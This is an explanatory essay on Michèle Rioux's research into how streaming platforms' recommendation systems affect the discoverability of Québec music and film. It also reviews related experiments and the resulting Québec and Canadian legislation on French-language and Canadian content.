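# Michèle Rioux on algorithms, AI recommendation systems and the diversity of cultural expressions

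## Who Michèle Rioux is and what she means by discoverability

Michèle Rioux is a political scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). She studies how the large streaming services and their recommendation software affect access to local culture. Her main case is the music and film of Québec, Canada's mostly French-speaking province. Her central concept is discoverability (in French, *découvrabilité*), which concerns how people come across works online, whether they look for them or a service puts them forward. Governments in Québec, Canada and France have taken up the term because a song can be in a catalogue of many millions of tracks and still never reach listeners where its writers live.

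Her work on culture is part of a wider study of trade. For years she directed the Centre d'études sur l'intégration et la mondialisation (CEIM), a UQAM research centre founded in 2001 that focuses on the political economy of globalization, according to CEIM's *Rapport d'activités 2017-2019*. Between 2014 and 2018, its researchers examined how Canada, the United States and Mexico pursued their interests under the North American Free Trade Agreement, including its terms on cultural industries. Her books have a similar focus. In *Governance Dilemmas in Canada, North America, and Beyond*, Rioux, Angel and colleagues (2022) took up the legacy of Stephen Clarkson, who spent over forty years analysing how economic change affects a country's ability to govern itself, a question much like the one Rioux asks about playlists.

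In 2017 CEIM created LATICCE, a laboratory that studies discoverability and how electronic commerce changes the cultural industries. Both belong to IEIM, the Montréal institute of international studies, which lists them as separate units (IEIM, 2026). *La découvrabilité en chantier* (2026), LATICCE's programme for a conference in Montréal that May, gives Rioux's current posts as full professor of political science at UQAM and director of LATICCE. It does not mention CEIM, whose annual review still carried her message from the director's office in 2021 (CEIM, 2021).

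The work on digital culture goes back to 2015, when Rioux and colleagues wrote a report for the French foreign ministry on applying UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions to digital networks. Rioux (2021) recalls in *Être ou ne pas être découvrable ?* that they found an imbalance between national and foreign works online, and that the convention did not fit the digital age. A grant of 213,849 dollars from Québec's culture ministry and research fund then paid for LATICCE's attempt to measure discoverability. The team tested music services from March to August 2019 and delivered its report in March 2021. Vlassis, Rioux and Tchéhouali also edited a book that grew out of exchanges with cultural industries and regulators in Québec and Belgium.

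Artificial intelligence appears by name in her record somewhat later. A laboratory report at UQAM says that in September 2022 she attended the first meeting of the advisory committee of CEIMIA, a Montréal centre of expertise in AI that was preparing a discoverability project. She has also continued to work on trade, and IEIM's *Articles scientifiques* includes a 2025 chapter she wrote with Brice Armel Simeu on CUSMA, the successor to the North American agreement. The organisers of the May 2026 conference scheduled her for two discussions, one on digital cultural sovereignty and the regulation of discoverability, and the other on "algorithmic sovereignty" at a time when people ask conversational search engines their questions.

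### The 2005 Convention and broadcast quotas

The Convention came out of a long dispute over film and trade. European governments had protected their film industries against Hollywood since the interwar years, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 allowed this. Christophe Magis, a communication scholar at Université Paris 8, recounts the later history in *Les mutations algorithmiques des politiques culturelles* (2024). France and Canada defended such measures in the 1990s as a "cultural exception", but developing countries saw the dispute as a quarrel among the rich. French and Canadian officials then promoted the word "diversity", which more states could accept. UNESCO adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2001 and the Convention in 2005.

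To protect the variety of ways in which groups and societies express their cultures, the Convention affirms the right of states to adopt cultural policies. Under its definition, these policies may concern the creation, production and distribution of cultural goods, as well as people's access to them. In *Découvrabilité de contenus*, Bisaillon, Boisnard and Rioux draw attention to access. If cultural policy includes access, it arguably includes what a streaming service shows its subscribers, although neither Spotify nor Netflix's streaming service existed when the Convention was adopted in 2005.

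Canada had a working policy of this kind in broadcasting. Radio frequencies are scarce, so a broadcaster needs a licence, and the regulator (the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, or CRTC) could attach conditions to it, such as a minimum share of Canadian works and a contribution to producing new ones. A quota worked because everyone tuned to a station heard the same programme. If a third of the songs were local, listeners who kept the radio on heard that same share.

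Streaming breaks that link. Bisaillon and colleagues describe a move from one programme for everybody, to a choice of playlists made by editors, to playlists that software assembles for each person from a profile of their tastes. A service could fill a third of its catalogue with Québec songs and a given subscriber might never come across one. When Bisaillon and colleagues wrote, the CRTC also exempted online services from the broadcasting rules under an order it had updated in 2012. Private operators defended this difference in treatment by arguing that consumers are in charge online and the software only reflects their tastes.

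### How a streaming service selects works for a subscriber

Selection starts with the catalogue, because a service can show only works that it has licensed, bought or produced. Music services try to carry nearly everything, since storage costs little and gaps give customers a reason to leave. But Rioux's team found very few Québec films on the transnational services.

Each work comes with metadata, structured information such as its performers, language, genre, place of production and unique identifier. A service can sort works by origin only if its data includes their origin. Rioux's team found no "Québec" category on Netflix, iTunes or YouTube, which makes it hard for even a determined viewer or researcher to list the Québec works available there.

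Editors at the service also choose works for playlists and prominent positions, and many subscribers see the same choice. This editorial curation resembles what a radio programmer or a record shop used to do.

The recommendation system then makes a different selection for each subscriber. Magis distinguishes two basic methods. Suppose a subscriber has played three songs by Québec singer-songwriters. Content-based filtering looks for other tracks in the same categories, such as the same genre or artists, and offers her those. Collaborative filtering doesn't need these categories. It looks for other subscribers who liked the same three songs, finds that many of them also liked a fourth, and offers her that one. Services can combine the two methods.

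Both methods need data. When a new subscriber has almost no listening history, the software has little to base recommendations on, a problem engineers call a cold start. The same problem affects new or obscure songs, because they appear in hardly anyone's history. Whether the software recommends a work can matter a great deal. Justin Basilico, a research director at Netflix, has said that personalised recommendations account for 80% of viewing on the service. Bisaillon and colleagues cite this figure against Netflix's argument that viewers decide for themselves and will skip local content that does not interest them.

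### Rioux's definition and its levels

Rioux and her team define discoverability as the set of processes that determine whether audiences can discover cultural works online. People may find a work themselves, or a service may present it to them without their looking for it. To measure discoverability, the team divided it into levels and called the method PVR, after presence, visibility and recommendation. An invented example, a new song in French by a Québec singer on a small independent label, shows how the levels work.

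Presence means that a person who looks for the song finds it, because it is in the catalogue. The song fails here if the label has no agreement with the service, or if a licence has lapsed. (In the team's tests most new Québec music passed, while presence dropped steeply for older songs, even successful ones.)

The second level is visibility, which means the service's editors have put the song where a person with matching tastes will easily find it. They may instead pass it over among the many new releases, or put it on a playlist that few people in Québec open.

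Recommendation, the third level, means that an automatic process offers subscribers the song, or others, that fit their preferences. The team divided this into concordance, relevance and novelty (how soon new releases appear). Content-based filtering has less to match if the song's metadata lack a genre or a language, and collaborative filtering has few listening histories to compare if only a few hundred people have played the song.

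At the fourth level, which Rioux's team calls consumed discoverability, the subscriber plays the song, though she may skip it after ten seconds. Outsiders cannot observe this without the platforms' data or a large survey, and the team reported that the platforms had shown no intention of making access to the data easier.

The missing level matters because use does not always rise in proportion to prominence, so a song that appears on twice as many screens may not gain twice as many listeners. Bisaillon and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Simo Hosio and two co-authors made an application on public displays progressively easier to find. At first, users needed three actions to open it. The researchers then added an assistant to the home page, and finally put the application's start screen there. As the application's share of all use rose, the proportion of people who launched it when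 they had the chance fell.

The levels only partly follow a fixed order. A service has to carry a song before it can recommend it, but its software may well recommend a song that no editor picked. The reference to preferences is a more serious limit. At the second and third levels, the team looks for works that fit what a person already likes. This is a good way to learn whether a fan of Québec music gets more of it, but researchers can learn much less this way about a teenager in Montréal who has never played a Québec song. The definition covers her too, since it includes works that people see without looking for them.

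In 2017 Québec's Observatoire de la culture et des communications, a public statistics body, had already defined discoverability as the capacity of cultural content to let itself be discovered easily by a consumer who looks for it, and to get itself offered to one who did not know it existed. Bisaillon, Boisnard and Rioux object that this definition treats a song like a living being with abilities of its own. They argue that it leaves out the intelligent action, human or artificial, that any process of discovery requires, and so limits what researchers can observe.

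Both definitions cover searching for a song and being shown one, and Rioux's team itself still writes of "the discoverability of cultural products". The choice of definition matters when nobody finds a song and someone has to work out why. If discoverability is a capacity of the song, the natural remedy is fuller metadata and more promotion. If it is a set of processes, the service's interface, playlists and software are also possible causes, and a regulator can examine them. Rioux's team holds that everyone in digital culture, not only the services, shares responsibility for the barriers.

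### Magis's criticism of the category

Magis accepts that discoverability arises from legitimate questions about cultural life online, but he objects to what institutions have made of it so far. He would strengthen the concept by putting political and economic intervention first. In his account, critics of the global media in the 1970s wanted to change who owned and financed cultural production. That demand weakened as international institutions adopted the term "diversity", though the term kept a link to a democratic ideal. Economists also had to argue over how to measure diversity, and they settled on three components: variety (how many different titles there are), balance (how evenly sales are spread across them) and disparity (how much the titles differ from one another). Magis thinks the literature on discoverability gives up most of this. It typically proposes training for artists,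 better metadata and digital skills, which help people adapt to existing recommendation systems. Where it mentions quotas, they amount to "diversity playlists". He also finds that it ignores standardization, even though a work in French can be as formulaic as any other, or come from a multinational company.

He criticizes reports from French-speaking institutions, including the Mission franco-québécoise sur la découvrabilité en ligne des contenus culturels francophones, which the culture ministers of Québec and France launched in April 2019. His bibliography contains nothing by Rioux, but the criticism still concerns her because her team took part in that mission and believes it influenced the two governments' approach.

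Rioux can answer some of Magis's criticism. He calls the measurement of discoverability rare and somewhat secondary, but it was LATICCE's main task, and LATICCE collected data repeatedly over 18 months. Bisaillon and colleagues, who include Rioux, also consider it reasonable to impose rules on platforms so that recommendations better match the origin of works to subscribers' locations and tastes. Magis had expected the term to draw governments away from regulating platforms, but Québec has since put it in the name of a law, which covers French-language cultural content online. The Comité-conseil sur la découvrabilité des contenus culturels (2026), which advises the province's culture minister, welcomes the law's adoption. Magis could fairly reply that a rule about what services display does not settle who owns them or who pays for new work.

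His other points are harder to meet. The solutions listed in the 2021 report are mostly for researchers, cultural organisations and their funders: consolidate expertise, build networks, turn the index into a source of market intelligence. The PVR method is also no measure of diversity in the economists' sense, because it tracks how the works on a reference list fare. A service that recommended the same ten Québec stars to everyone could score well on concordance while the variety of what people hear shrank. (The team noticed something like this in its test of Google's music service, which kept returning to the artists one would expect.)

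Rioux has least to offer on standardization. The reference lists for music consist of official new releases and forty years of nominations for the Québec recording industry's awards. Rioux's team concedes that people can always dispute such lists and the definition of local content behind them, but it is referring to disputes over what counts as a Québec work. A French-language hit written to an international formula counts as much as any other song on the lists.

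## Whether recommendation systems make culture more uniform

Much of the concern about discoverability comes from a fear that streaming will leave people in Montréal, Lyon and Chicago with the same songs and films. Critics call this homogenization. The word can mean a fall in the variety of works that services offer, or a fall in the variety that people actually consume. The argument runs roughly as follows:

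1. Listening and viewing move from local radio, television and shops to a few global platforms.
2. Recommendation steers much of what people play there.
3. Recommendation favours works that are already popular, or that come from large foreign industries.
4. Local and niche works therefore lose their audience, and the variety of what people consume falls.

Rioux and her colleagues state some of this and imply the rest. Rioux writes that people, especially those aged 15 to 35, consume more and more culture on global platforms, and she regards this as a threat to Québec's identity. Bisaillon and colleagues add the claim about steering. The team is more careful about bias. It hypothesised that barriers limit the discoverability of local works, but a barrier can be a missing licence as well as a skewed algorithm. The point about popularity comes from a literature review annexed to the full report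 by Rioux. Software that filters by popularity favours works that are already known, so successful works become more successful.

Rioux mostly implies, rather than states, that variety falls. She calls discoverability a determining element of the diversity of cultural expressions, but her team measured what services offered, not what people played. In another annex, written in 2018, LATICCE researcher Guy-Philippe Wells said it remained to be seen whether cultural diversity was shrinking.

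### Films missing from the catalogue

On a single reference day, LATICCE searched three services for the 29 Québec films produced in 2016. It found none on Netflix, 10 on iTunes and 19 on YouTube's paid service. The team kept checking for three years and saw little change. A few new films appeared on iTunes and YouTube, but the only addition on Netflix was *Jusqu'au déclin*, the first Québec film that Netflix had produced. Meanwhile, subscribers in Québec could choose from dozens of films from many other countries.

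These numbers are striking, but they measure what is in the catalogue rather than what is recommended. Rioux notes that algorithms cannot promote Québec films because so few are available. She suggests that release windows (the periods reserved for cinemas, television and so on) and rights management may be causes. The business model probably matters too. A shop that sells or rents films one at a time risks little by listing an obscure one, whereas a subscription service usually has to pay for a licence before anyone watches. If these are the causes, a better recommendation system would not have raised the number of Québec films on Netflix above 29.

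The test does support a claim about what services offer, since a household with only Netflix had almost no recent Québec films to choose from. It is harder to say whether this was a decline, because the team did not report how many of the same films a video shop or television channel would have offered.

### One simulated listener on three music services

The music test, which ran from March to August 2019, deals more directly with recommendation. LATICCE studied Apple Music, Spotify and Google Play Music, which has since closed. Québec suits this kind of research because multinational record companies have been largely absent there since the 1980s and most of its artists sing in French. Researchers can therefore list the local repertoire and search for it, as the team did with new releases and past award nominees.

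The team then invented a listener, a woman in her early thirties named LATICCIA, and opened a paid account for her on each service. For 21 weeks she bought music, added it to her library, and listened to the services' playlists and one of her own. She followed a strict script and played only Québec songs in French, some from the popular repertoire and some by newcomers in urban music. The researchers looked at what each service then recommended to her.

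Bisaillon and colleagues explain how they scored the proposals, ten tracks at a time. Concordance (C) is the number of tracks whose main performer appears on the list of past nominees. Relevance (P, for *pertinence*) is the number by Québec performers singing in French. Novelty (N) is the number that are official Québec releases of that week. The recommendation score is

R = 4 × (C/2 + P + N),

which gives a maximum of 100. They halved concordance because a listener who keeps getting the same familiar artists may tire of them. Spotify scored 40 for the week of 19 August 2019.

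A broader index combines this score with the presence of older songs, the presence of new songs, and visibility, which is the number of new releases in the service's weekly playlist of new music. In two successive weeks of August, the index was 38.66 and 41.54 for Spotify, and 33.23 and 32.35 for iTunes. Presence was very high, while visibility and recommendation were very low. Rioux gives an overall result of 50 out of 100 for the simulated listener and calls it weak. Bisaillon and colleagues do not show how that 50 relates to the weekly figures.

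A score of 50 does not mean that half the songs were wrong. If a service recommends ten Québec songs in French, all by artists on the list of nominees, but none of them came out that week, it scores 60. If the artists are not on the list either, it scores 40, although every song is of the kind that LATICCIA plays. The playlists also had different purposes. Apple's New Music Mix and Spotify's Release Radar present recent music, so it is fair to score them on novelty. Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" was apparently not presented as a playlist of recent music.

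The team's descriptions of what went wrong are more informative than the score. Apple produced no automatic playlist for about the first six weeks. The playlist it then produced mixed genres and languages chaotically and kept suggesting new material unrelated to her listening history. Google made suggestions from the first day and stayed close to French-language Québec music, but it kept returning to predictable, established artists. Spotify did best overall, though it offered many songs far from her narrow taste. None of the services gave her what she was looking for in any of the 21 weeks.

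Only Google's failure looks like homogenization. Apple and Spotify offered this listener more variety than she wanted. That poor match with her taste makes it harder for a Québec singer to reach her and weakens the services' advertising claims about personalization, but it isn't evidence of uniformity. To find that, the team would have needed to check whether the playlists of several listeners with different tastes grew more alike.

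One listener's experience also cannot establish a general bias. The software may have served her badly because it undervalues Québec music, or because it serves anyone with narrow tastes badly, such as a Texan who plays only Texan country music. It would help to do what Rioux suggests for further work on film, which is to survey a representative group of Québec users over time and compare the results with the rest of Canada and with countries such as France, Belgium and Spain. She also acknowledges that the measurements cover only the transnational platforms. They leave out search engines, social networks, radio promotion, television and word of mouth, any of which might lead a listener to a Québec song.

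### Netflix's reply that viewers decide

In 2019 Netflix made the opposing case to the panel of experts, chaired by Janet Yale, that was reviewing Canada's communications laws. According to Bisaillon and colleagues, Netflix argued that consumers decide what they watch on an on-demand service and will avoid content that does not interest them, whatever the rules require. It also argued that quotas would favour quantity over quality, and that services would spend money to reach an arbitrary number of productions at subscribers' expense.

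Bisaillon and colleagues respond that Netflix did not mention its own tools for matching works to subscribers. They cite its research director's figure that 80% of viewing comes from personalised recommendations. If that is right, subscribers usually choose from a selection that Netflix has already made.

However, the figure shows only how people found what they watched, not what they would have watched without recommendations. If the software predicts tastes well, most viewing will start from a recommendation even if viewers' own tastes fully determine what they watch. To find out whether recommendations change what people watch, someone would have to alter them for some subscribers and compare those subscribers' viewing with everyone else's. Outsiders cannot do this without the company's cooperation.

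Netflix's argument has a gap too, because viewers cannot choose a film that is not in the catalogue, and none of the 29 films was in it. Netflix also takes tastes as given, while Rioux links the shortage of local films to how people come to like them.

### A later experiment with 960 listeners

In *Recommandations algorithmiques et découverte des contenus francophones sur les plateformes de streaming*, Jamet, Lumeau and colleagues (2025) asked whether recommendation software reflects a taste for local music equally well in a small market and a large one. Romuald Jamet, of Québec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, led the project, and the culture ministries of Québec and France paid for it. The researchers consider the software biased if it gives a Québec listener less local music than an American listener who likes local music just as much.

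The researchers created 960 fictitious Spotify users, a third each in France, Québec and the United States. Every day for five weeks from 8 October 2024, each account submitted five songs, the maximum allowed, to a function that Spotify offered at the time to outside programmers, and the researchers recorded the twenty similar songs it returned. The accounts did not play any music. Depending on the account, all, 60%, 40% or none of the submitted songs were local. The others were American songs in English for accounts in France and Québec, and French songs in French for American accounts.

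Half the accounts kept submitting songs that fitted their original taste, regardless of what the system recommended. The table gives the average share of local music in the recommendations for those that submitted only local songs.

| Recommended songs | France | Québec | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced in the country (for Québec, in Canada) | 86.7% | 80.8% | 76.4% |
| In the main local language | 89.8% | 93% | 93% |
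| Both | 80.5% | 76.5% | 70.3% |

Jamet and colleagues found no bias against the small markets when they compared songs by place of production. American accounts received the smallest share of their own country's music. When they compared songs by language, they found a small bias against French, but not for the Québec accounts that submitted only local songs, which are the closest to LATICCIA. Those accounts got as much French as the equivalent American accounts got English. The gap between the languages appeared when accounts had mixed tastes. When 60% of the submitted songs were in the local language, its share of the recommendations was about 57% in the United States, 55% in Québec and 53% in France.

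From the eighth day, the other half of the accounts drew their five songs at random from the previous day's twenty recommendations, so small shifts in the recommendations built on one another. Among Québec accounts that had begun with only local songs, the Canadian share of recommendations fell to 37% by the last day. The French-language share was still about 80%, which suggests that French-language music from other countries had replaced much of the Canadian music. The local share fell below half in France and declined much less in the United States. By the end, American music made up nearly 30% of recommendations to American accounts that had begun with none, while accounts in France and Québec that had begun with no local music still got almost none.

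This is the best evidence here for the view that recommendation favours large industries, but it depends on an extreme assumption. Real listeners skip songs they dislike and go back to old favourites. Jamet and colleagues call their model of replaying rather a caricature, and they cite research showing that people play relatively few recommendations. They also mention experiments in which people followed recommendations that had nothing to do with their tastes, so the model is not absurd. The function they tested was probably close, but not identical, to what subscribers get. Spotify withdrew it a few weeks later, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The software may have favoured English-language songs because data from a worldwide audience suggested listeners would like them, or because it had more of them to draw on. The researchers do not rule out a deliberate commercial choice.

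How much this matters depends on how much of people's listening comes from recommendations. For music, the share seems much lower than Netflix's 80%. Spotify's co-founder Daniel Ek has put it at 30%, including playlists made by editors. Jamet's team also interviewed 37 subscribers in France and Québec, who mostly treated recommendations as one source of new music alongside friends and the radio. Several found the French-language suggestions too mainstream.

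Yet Québec music has a small audience online. Jamet and colleagues cite official statistics in which French-language Québec music accounts for less than 5% of online plays in the province, and English-language music from elsewhere for 83%. No local song reached the weekly top 50 for streaming, although 8 of the 20 best-selling physical albums of 2023 came from Québec. People who still buy albums are an unusual group, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if Spotify's software mostly returns the mix it receives, bias in the software is probably not the main reason the share is so low. The interviews suggest another possible reason. Many interviewees want background music while they work or exercise, and people said French songs are less suitable for this because lyrics in their own language demand attention.

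### Variety for one listener and variety for everyone

An individual's listening can become more varied while a whole population's becomes less so, so evidence about local music does not settle the question of variety. For example, a hundred people might each listen to ten singers, with hardly any in common. If a service introduces them all to the same five stars, each person now hears fifteen singers, but a large part of all listening goes to the same five. The literature review annexed to the report by Rioux cites a 2009 study by Fleder and colleagues for this possibility.

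The same review includes evidence against narrowing. Smith and colleagues found that the hundred most popular DVDs made up 85% of rentals in shops but only 35% online. People who rent online might have more unusual tastes, so the researchers looked at what happened when video shops closed and their customers had to go online. Those customers became less likely to rent a blockbuster and more likely to choose an obscure title. This is good evidence that a large catalogue broadens what people consume, but weaker evidence about the effect of recommendation, because the customers gained a bigger selection and new ways to search it at the same time. The review also quotes Bourreau's conclusion that automatic recommendation systems have ambiguous effects on the diversity of consumption.

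Jamet and colleagues are more positive. They read earlier research on listening data as showing that people who use recommendations most have more varied listening and discover more, at least in the short and medium term. But curious listeners may use every tool available, in which case recommendations would explain little of the difference. Jamet and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Ashton Anderson and colleagues, who examined Spotify in 2020. That study associated algorithm-led listening with less diversity and found that people whose listening became more varied did so by relying less on recommendations.

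The accounts that replayed their recommendations fit the pattern in Fleder's study quite well. A Québec account that began with only local songs was later recommended songs from a wider range of countries, giving that listener more variety. At the same time, recommendations became more similar between the accounts in France and the United States that had begun with only local music, because American songs took a growing share in France. Jamet and colleagues recorded the songs' origins and languages but not the number of different songs, so their results don't show whether listeners in different countries were also getting more of the same titles.

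## Control of data and revenue, and the laws proposed in Québec and Canada

Nobody outside Netflix or Spotify can check how much recommendations change what people play, because only the companies hold the records. Rioux treats this as a question of power. *Mesure de la découvrabilité des produits musicaux et audiovisuels québécois* (Rioux, 2021) describes cultural industries changing while digital companies control data, information flows and "l'intelligence algorithmique" (algorithmic intelligence). The data include what each subscriber plays and skips. Information flows cover the songs that reach subscribers and the figures that artists receive. Algorithmic intelligence is, roughly, the ability to use this data to predict what someone will play next.

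If a Québec singer's plays on a streaming service fall by half in a month, she can't tell whether the service stopped recommending her songs or recommended them to people who skipped them. She might approach the service's editors in the first case and look for a different audience in the second. Regulators lack this information too. If they required services to recommend a certain share of local music, they would need the services' own logs to check compliance.

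Rioux writes of a "total" absence of information, which goes too far. In *Encadrement législatif relatif à la découvrabilité des contenus culturels francophones*, Rioux, Wells and colleagues (2024) explain that Québec's cultural statistics body uses Luminate, a commercial firm with access to raw data from some services. They also cite a French study of fake plays for which Deezer, Qobuz and Spotify cooperated with a public body. In *Écoute musicale en ligne*, Cyr (2026) announced a study by Québec's French-language commissioner on the place of French and of national artists in what people listen to in Québec, Canada and 24 countries. Totals like these show what people play, but explaining them also requires knowing what the services offered and what listeners turned down.

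Some of the best support for Rioux's view comes from the industry. DIMA, the trade association for Amazon, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube, compares consumption data to intellectual property in its *Consultation publique sur le projet de loi n° 109* (2025), because the data reveal market shares, customers' preferences and competitive position. Data are only part of the platforms' power, though, since Netflix also decides which films to license.

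### How services divide subscription money

The 2024 text is a brief that LATICCE sent to Québec's government during a consultation on a future law. It deals mainly with music, and it also criticizes how services divide subscription revenue. Services pool subscriptions and divide the money by number of plays, so people who listen a great deal strongly influence where everyone's money goes. Rioux and colleagues want services to divide each person's subscription among the artists that person plays, which they call user-centric payment.

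Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and in a month one plays a global star 90 times while the other plays a Québec artist 10 times. Leaving aside the platform's share, pooled payment divides the $20 across all 100 plays, so the star gets $18 and the Québec artist $2. This means $8 of the second subscriber's $10 goes to a star she never played. Under user-centric payment, each artist gets $10. DIMA's average of about 70% paid out in royalties implies that the service keeps about 30%. At that rate, the star gets $12.60 and the Québec artist $1.40 under pooled payment, and each gets $7 under user-centric payment.

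More generally, if subscriber i pays fᵢ and plays Nᵢ tracks, of which nᵢ are by a given artist, that artist receives

pooled: (Σ fᵢ) × (Σ nᵢ / Σ Nᵢ)

user-centric: Σ (fᵢ × nᵢ / Nᵢ).

The two amounts are equal if everyone pays the same price and plays the same number of tracks. Changing the method therefore helps Québec artists only if their listeners play fewer tracks than average for what they pay. If the fan of the Québec artist had played 90 tracks and the fan of the star 10, user-centric payment would have cut the Québec artist's income from $18 to $10. The brief gives no figures on how heavily fans of Québec music listen. It mentions some research on alternative models and recommends more on how a change would affect Québec's industry, though it predicts an improvement.

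They also apply the argument to countries, writing that a state with few people can lose much of the value of its subscriptions because of the behaviour of more populous states. This could happen only if a service pooled subscription money across borders. If each country had its own pool, heavy listeners abroad would not affect Québec's money, although listeners in Ontario would if the pool covered all of Canada. The brief cites no contracts or royalty accounts to show how services form their pools.

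Even in a worldwide pool, whether a country loses would depend on how much its subscribers listen for each dollar they pay, not on its population. Imagine ten subscribers in a small country and a thousand in a large one, all paying $10 and playing 100 tracks. The small country's subscribers put in $100, and their plays determine where $100 goes. If they played only 50 tracks each, their plays would direct about $50, and the other half of their money would go to artists played in the large country. If they played 200 tracks each, their plays would direct about $198. A smaller population makes the possible loss or gain larger in proportion.

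By contrast, DIMA says that Québec's recorded-music sector receives five times more in Spotify royalties from plays of French-Canadian music outside the province, apparently compared with plays inside it. This benefits the sector, but we can't tell from the figure where Québec subscribers' money goes. A few international successes could also account for much of this income. DIMA itself mentions Patrick Watson's "Je te laisserai des mots", the first French-language track to pass a billion plays on Spotify.

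The brief makes a stronger case on fraud. People can pay click farms, which run automated accounts, to play a track over and over. When royalties come from a common pool, an account that costs $10 can draw far more than $10 if it plays music all day, whereas under user-centric payment it can never direct more than its own subscription. Rioux and colleagues cite the French study, which found that at least 1% to 3% of plays in France were fake, counting only those the services had detected. They extrapolate this rate to the world and estimate that hundreds of millions of dollars a year probably go to manipulated recordings, which is plausible if worldwide royalties exceed about $10 billion.

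### The duties proposed in 2024

The brief supports a right to discoverability, which the culture minister's expert committee had recommended in January 2024, but argues that the right will remain abstract if nobody measures how people exercise it. It calls for a law requiring services to treat local works fairly relative to similar foreign works and to disclose the main factors that affect discoverability in their algorithms. Services would also have to report on the presence, visibility and recommendation of Québec works, both in Québec and abroad, in a form that public authorities could verify. Presence, visibility and recommendation are the three levels of the laboratory's own PVR method.

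Another duty concerns raw data. Services would give a Québec organisation their number of subscribers in the province and anonymised records of use. The authors favour the Observatoire de la culture et des communications for this and say it would need substantial new resources. They also ask for standard metadata, compulsory for publicly funded productions, with international identifiers and a geographical code that separates Québec from the rest of Canada. (The same brief proposes voluntary measures too, including a "nudge unit", partly because its authors doubt that Québec can easily constrain transnational companies.)

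The brief's method for identifying users in Québec would be hard to apply as written. It says services can identify them by their MAC address, a number that identifies a device's network hardware. A MAC address doesn't show where a device is, and websites don't normally receive it because it is used to move data within a local network. A billing address or an internet (IP) address would work better, though subscribers can disguise their IP address with a virtual private network. The principle that a service should follow the law where its subscribers live doesn't depend on how the service locates them.

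Deciding what counts as a Québec work is harder. Rioux and colleagues object that Luminate classifies music by performer alone, so a song by foreign writers counts if a Canadian sings it, but a song by Québec writers doesn't count if a foreigner sings it. They prefer the CRTC's approach, which also considers who wrote the music and the words. DIMA gives the example of a Québec singer who works with Canadian, British and Australian songwriters and an American producer, then releases the recording on a European label. It says that the data record companies send to services have no field for nationality, and that services cannot add one on their own. Rioux and colleagues' brief also starts with metadata supplied by artists and producers, so the two positions are closer than they seem, but someone still has to choose the criteria for a Québec work.

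### What Québec enacted

Québec's government introduced Bill 109 in May 2025. The National Assembly adopted it unanimously on 11 December (BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content*, 2025). The final text (Québec Official Publisher, *Bill 109, An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec*, 2025) covers online video and audio services and makers of televisions and connected devices. The table compares it with the brief.

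| Proposal in the 2024 brief | Bill 109 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Right to discoverability | Yes, in Québec's Charter of human rights and freedoms, "to the extent and according to the standards provided for by law" |
| Fair treatment of local works | No general rule; the government may set quotas and duties on recommendation, promotion and display for French-language content |
| Disclosure of the main ranking factors | No explicit duty, though inspectors may demand information needed to apply the Act |
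| Verifiable discoverability reports | The minister reports at least every three years, using information that services must supply on request |
| Usage data for a public statistics body | Services give non-personal data to the minister, who may pass them to the Institut de la statistique du Québec |
| Standard metadata | The government may set standards by regulation |
| User-centric royalties | No |

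The overlap doesn't show that Rioux's team influenced the law. The brief credits the expert committee with proposing the right and the transfer of data to the statistics body. The Act also defines discoverability partly as a "capability to be found easily", which is close to the definition that Bisaillon, Boisnard and Rioux had criticised for treating works as if they had abilities. The wording may matter little in practice, since the government can regulate how services recommend and display works.

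A bigger difference is that the Act protects French, while Rioux's laboratory measured how local works fared. The brief would have favoured works in French without excluding Québec works in English, in Indigenous languages or without words. The Act promotes original French-language content "from Québec or elsewhere in the world", so a service might meet a quota with songs from Paris while a Montréal band that sings in English gets no help. Jamet's experiment suggests this could happen, since French-language music from other countries seemed to replace much of the Canadian music recommended to some Québec accounts.

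The Act also gives officials more data without making the data public. It denies everyone a right of access to documents containing the information that services give the minister, so a singer or an independent laboratory will depend on the minister's reports and on whatever the statistics institute publishes.

The Act does not change royalties, but it provides for a fund. A service can agree with the minister on substitute measures for up to four years if they achieve the Act's aims at least as well. Any money the service pays under such an agreement supports French-language content online, as do the administrative penalties. A company that disobeys a ministerial order risks a penalty of $15,000, or a fine of $30,000 to $300,000 for a first offence, and each further day of disobedience counts as a separate violation. One $15,000 penalty is trivial for Apple or Amazon, but daily penalties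 for a year would total nearly $5.5 million.

The Act's effect depends on decisions it leaves to the government. It sets no commencement date, no required percentage of French-language content and no detailed criteria for that content. The percentage became an election issue in September 2026, when Plante (2026) reported in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* that the Parti québécois aimed to require 30% French-language content from the large platforms.

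### Federal contributions and discoverability rules

The federal Parliament passed the Online Streaming Act in 2023, which brought online services under the CRTC's authority. The regulator has since concentrated on financial contributions. In 2024 it decided that streaming services must pay base contributions to Canadian funds, and in May 2026 that foreign services must invest 15% of their Canadian revenue in Canadian programmes.

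On 3 June the culture minister, Marc Miller, asked the CRTC to reconsider the 15% decision and promised $600 million of public money for the audio and audiovisual sectors. According to Le Journal de Joliette's *Le secteur culturel critique la décision d'Ottawa sur la diffusion en continu* (2026), the government suggested that subscribers would have faced higher prices, and the actors' union ACTRA answered that taxpayers would now pay what wealthy companies should have paid.

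The services then made no new payments by the 31 August deadline, according to Legree (2026) in *Streamers refuse to make scheduled 'Cancon' payments under Online Streaming Act*. In November, Geist (2026) noted in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* that the government had allocated its $600 million largely along the lines of the CRTC's 2024 decision, at more than double the cost and for a single year ending in March 2027. The government had still not issued the new policy direction it had promised the CRTC. Miller insisted that streaming companies would eventually have to pay but would not say when, Van Dyk (2026) reported in *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*.

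Rules on discoverability are at an earlier stage. *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported in late August that, despite American pressure in trade talks, the CRTC would determine how services must make Canadian content available and visible, but was still settling the dates of its proceedings. *L'auditoire au centre* (2026), Nordicity's study for the CRTC, concludes that the regulator cannot dictate tastes but can make sure that Canadian and Indigenous works are present, accessible and suitably prominent, and leave the final choice to audiences. This corresponds fairly closely to presence and visibility in the PVR method, but less clearly to personalised recommendation.

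Federal contributions address part of Rioux's concern about revenue. They can fund a new album or film before its release, but they don't restore the link between a listener's subscription and the artists she plays, which was the goal of user-centric payment in the brief.

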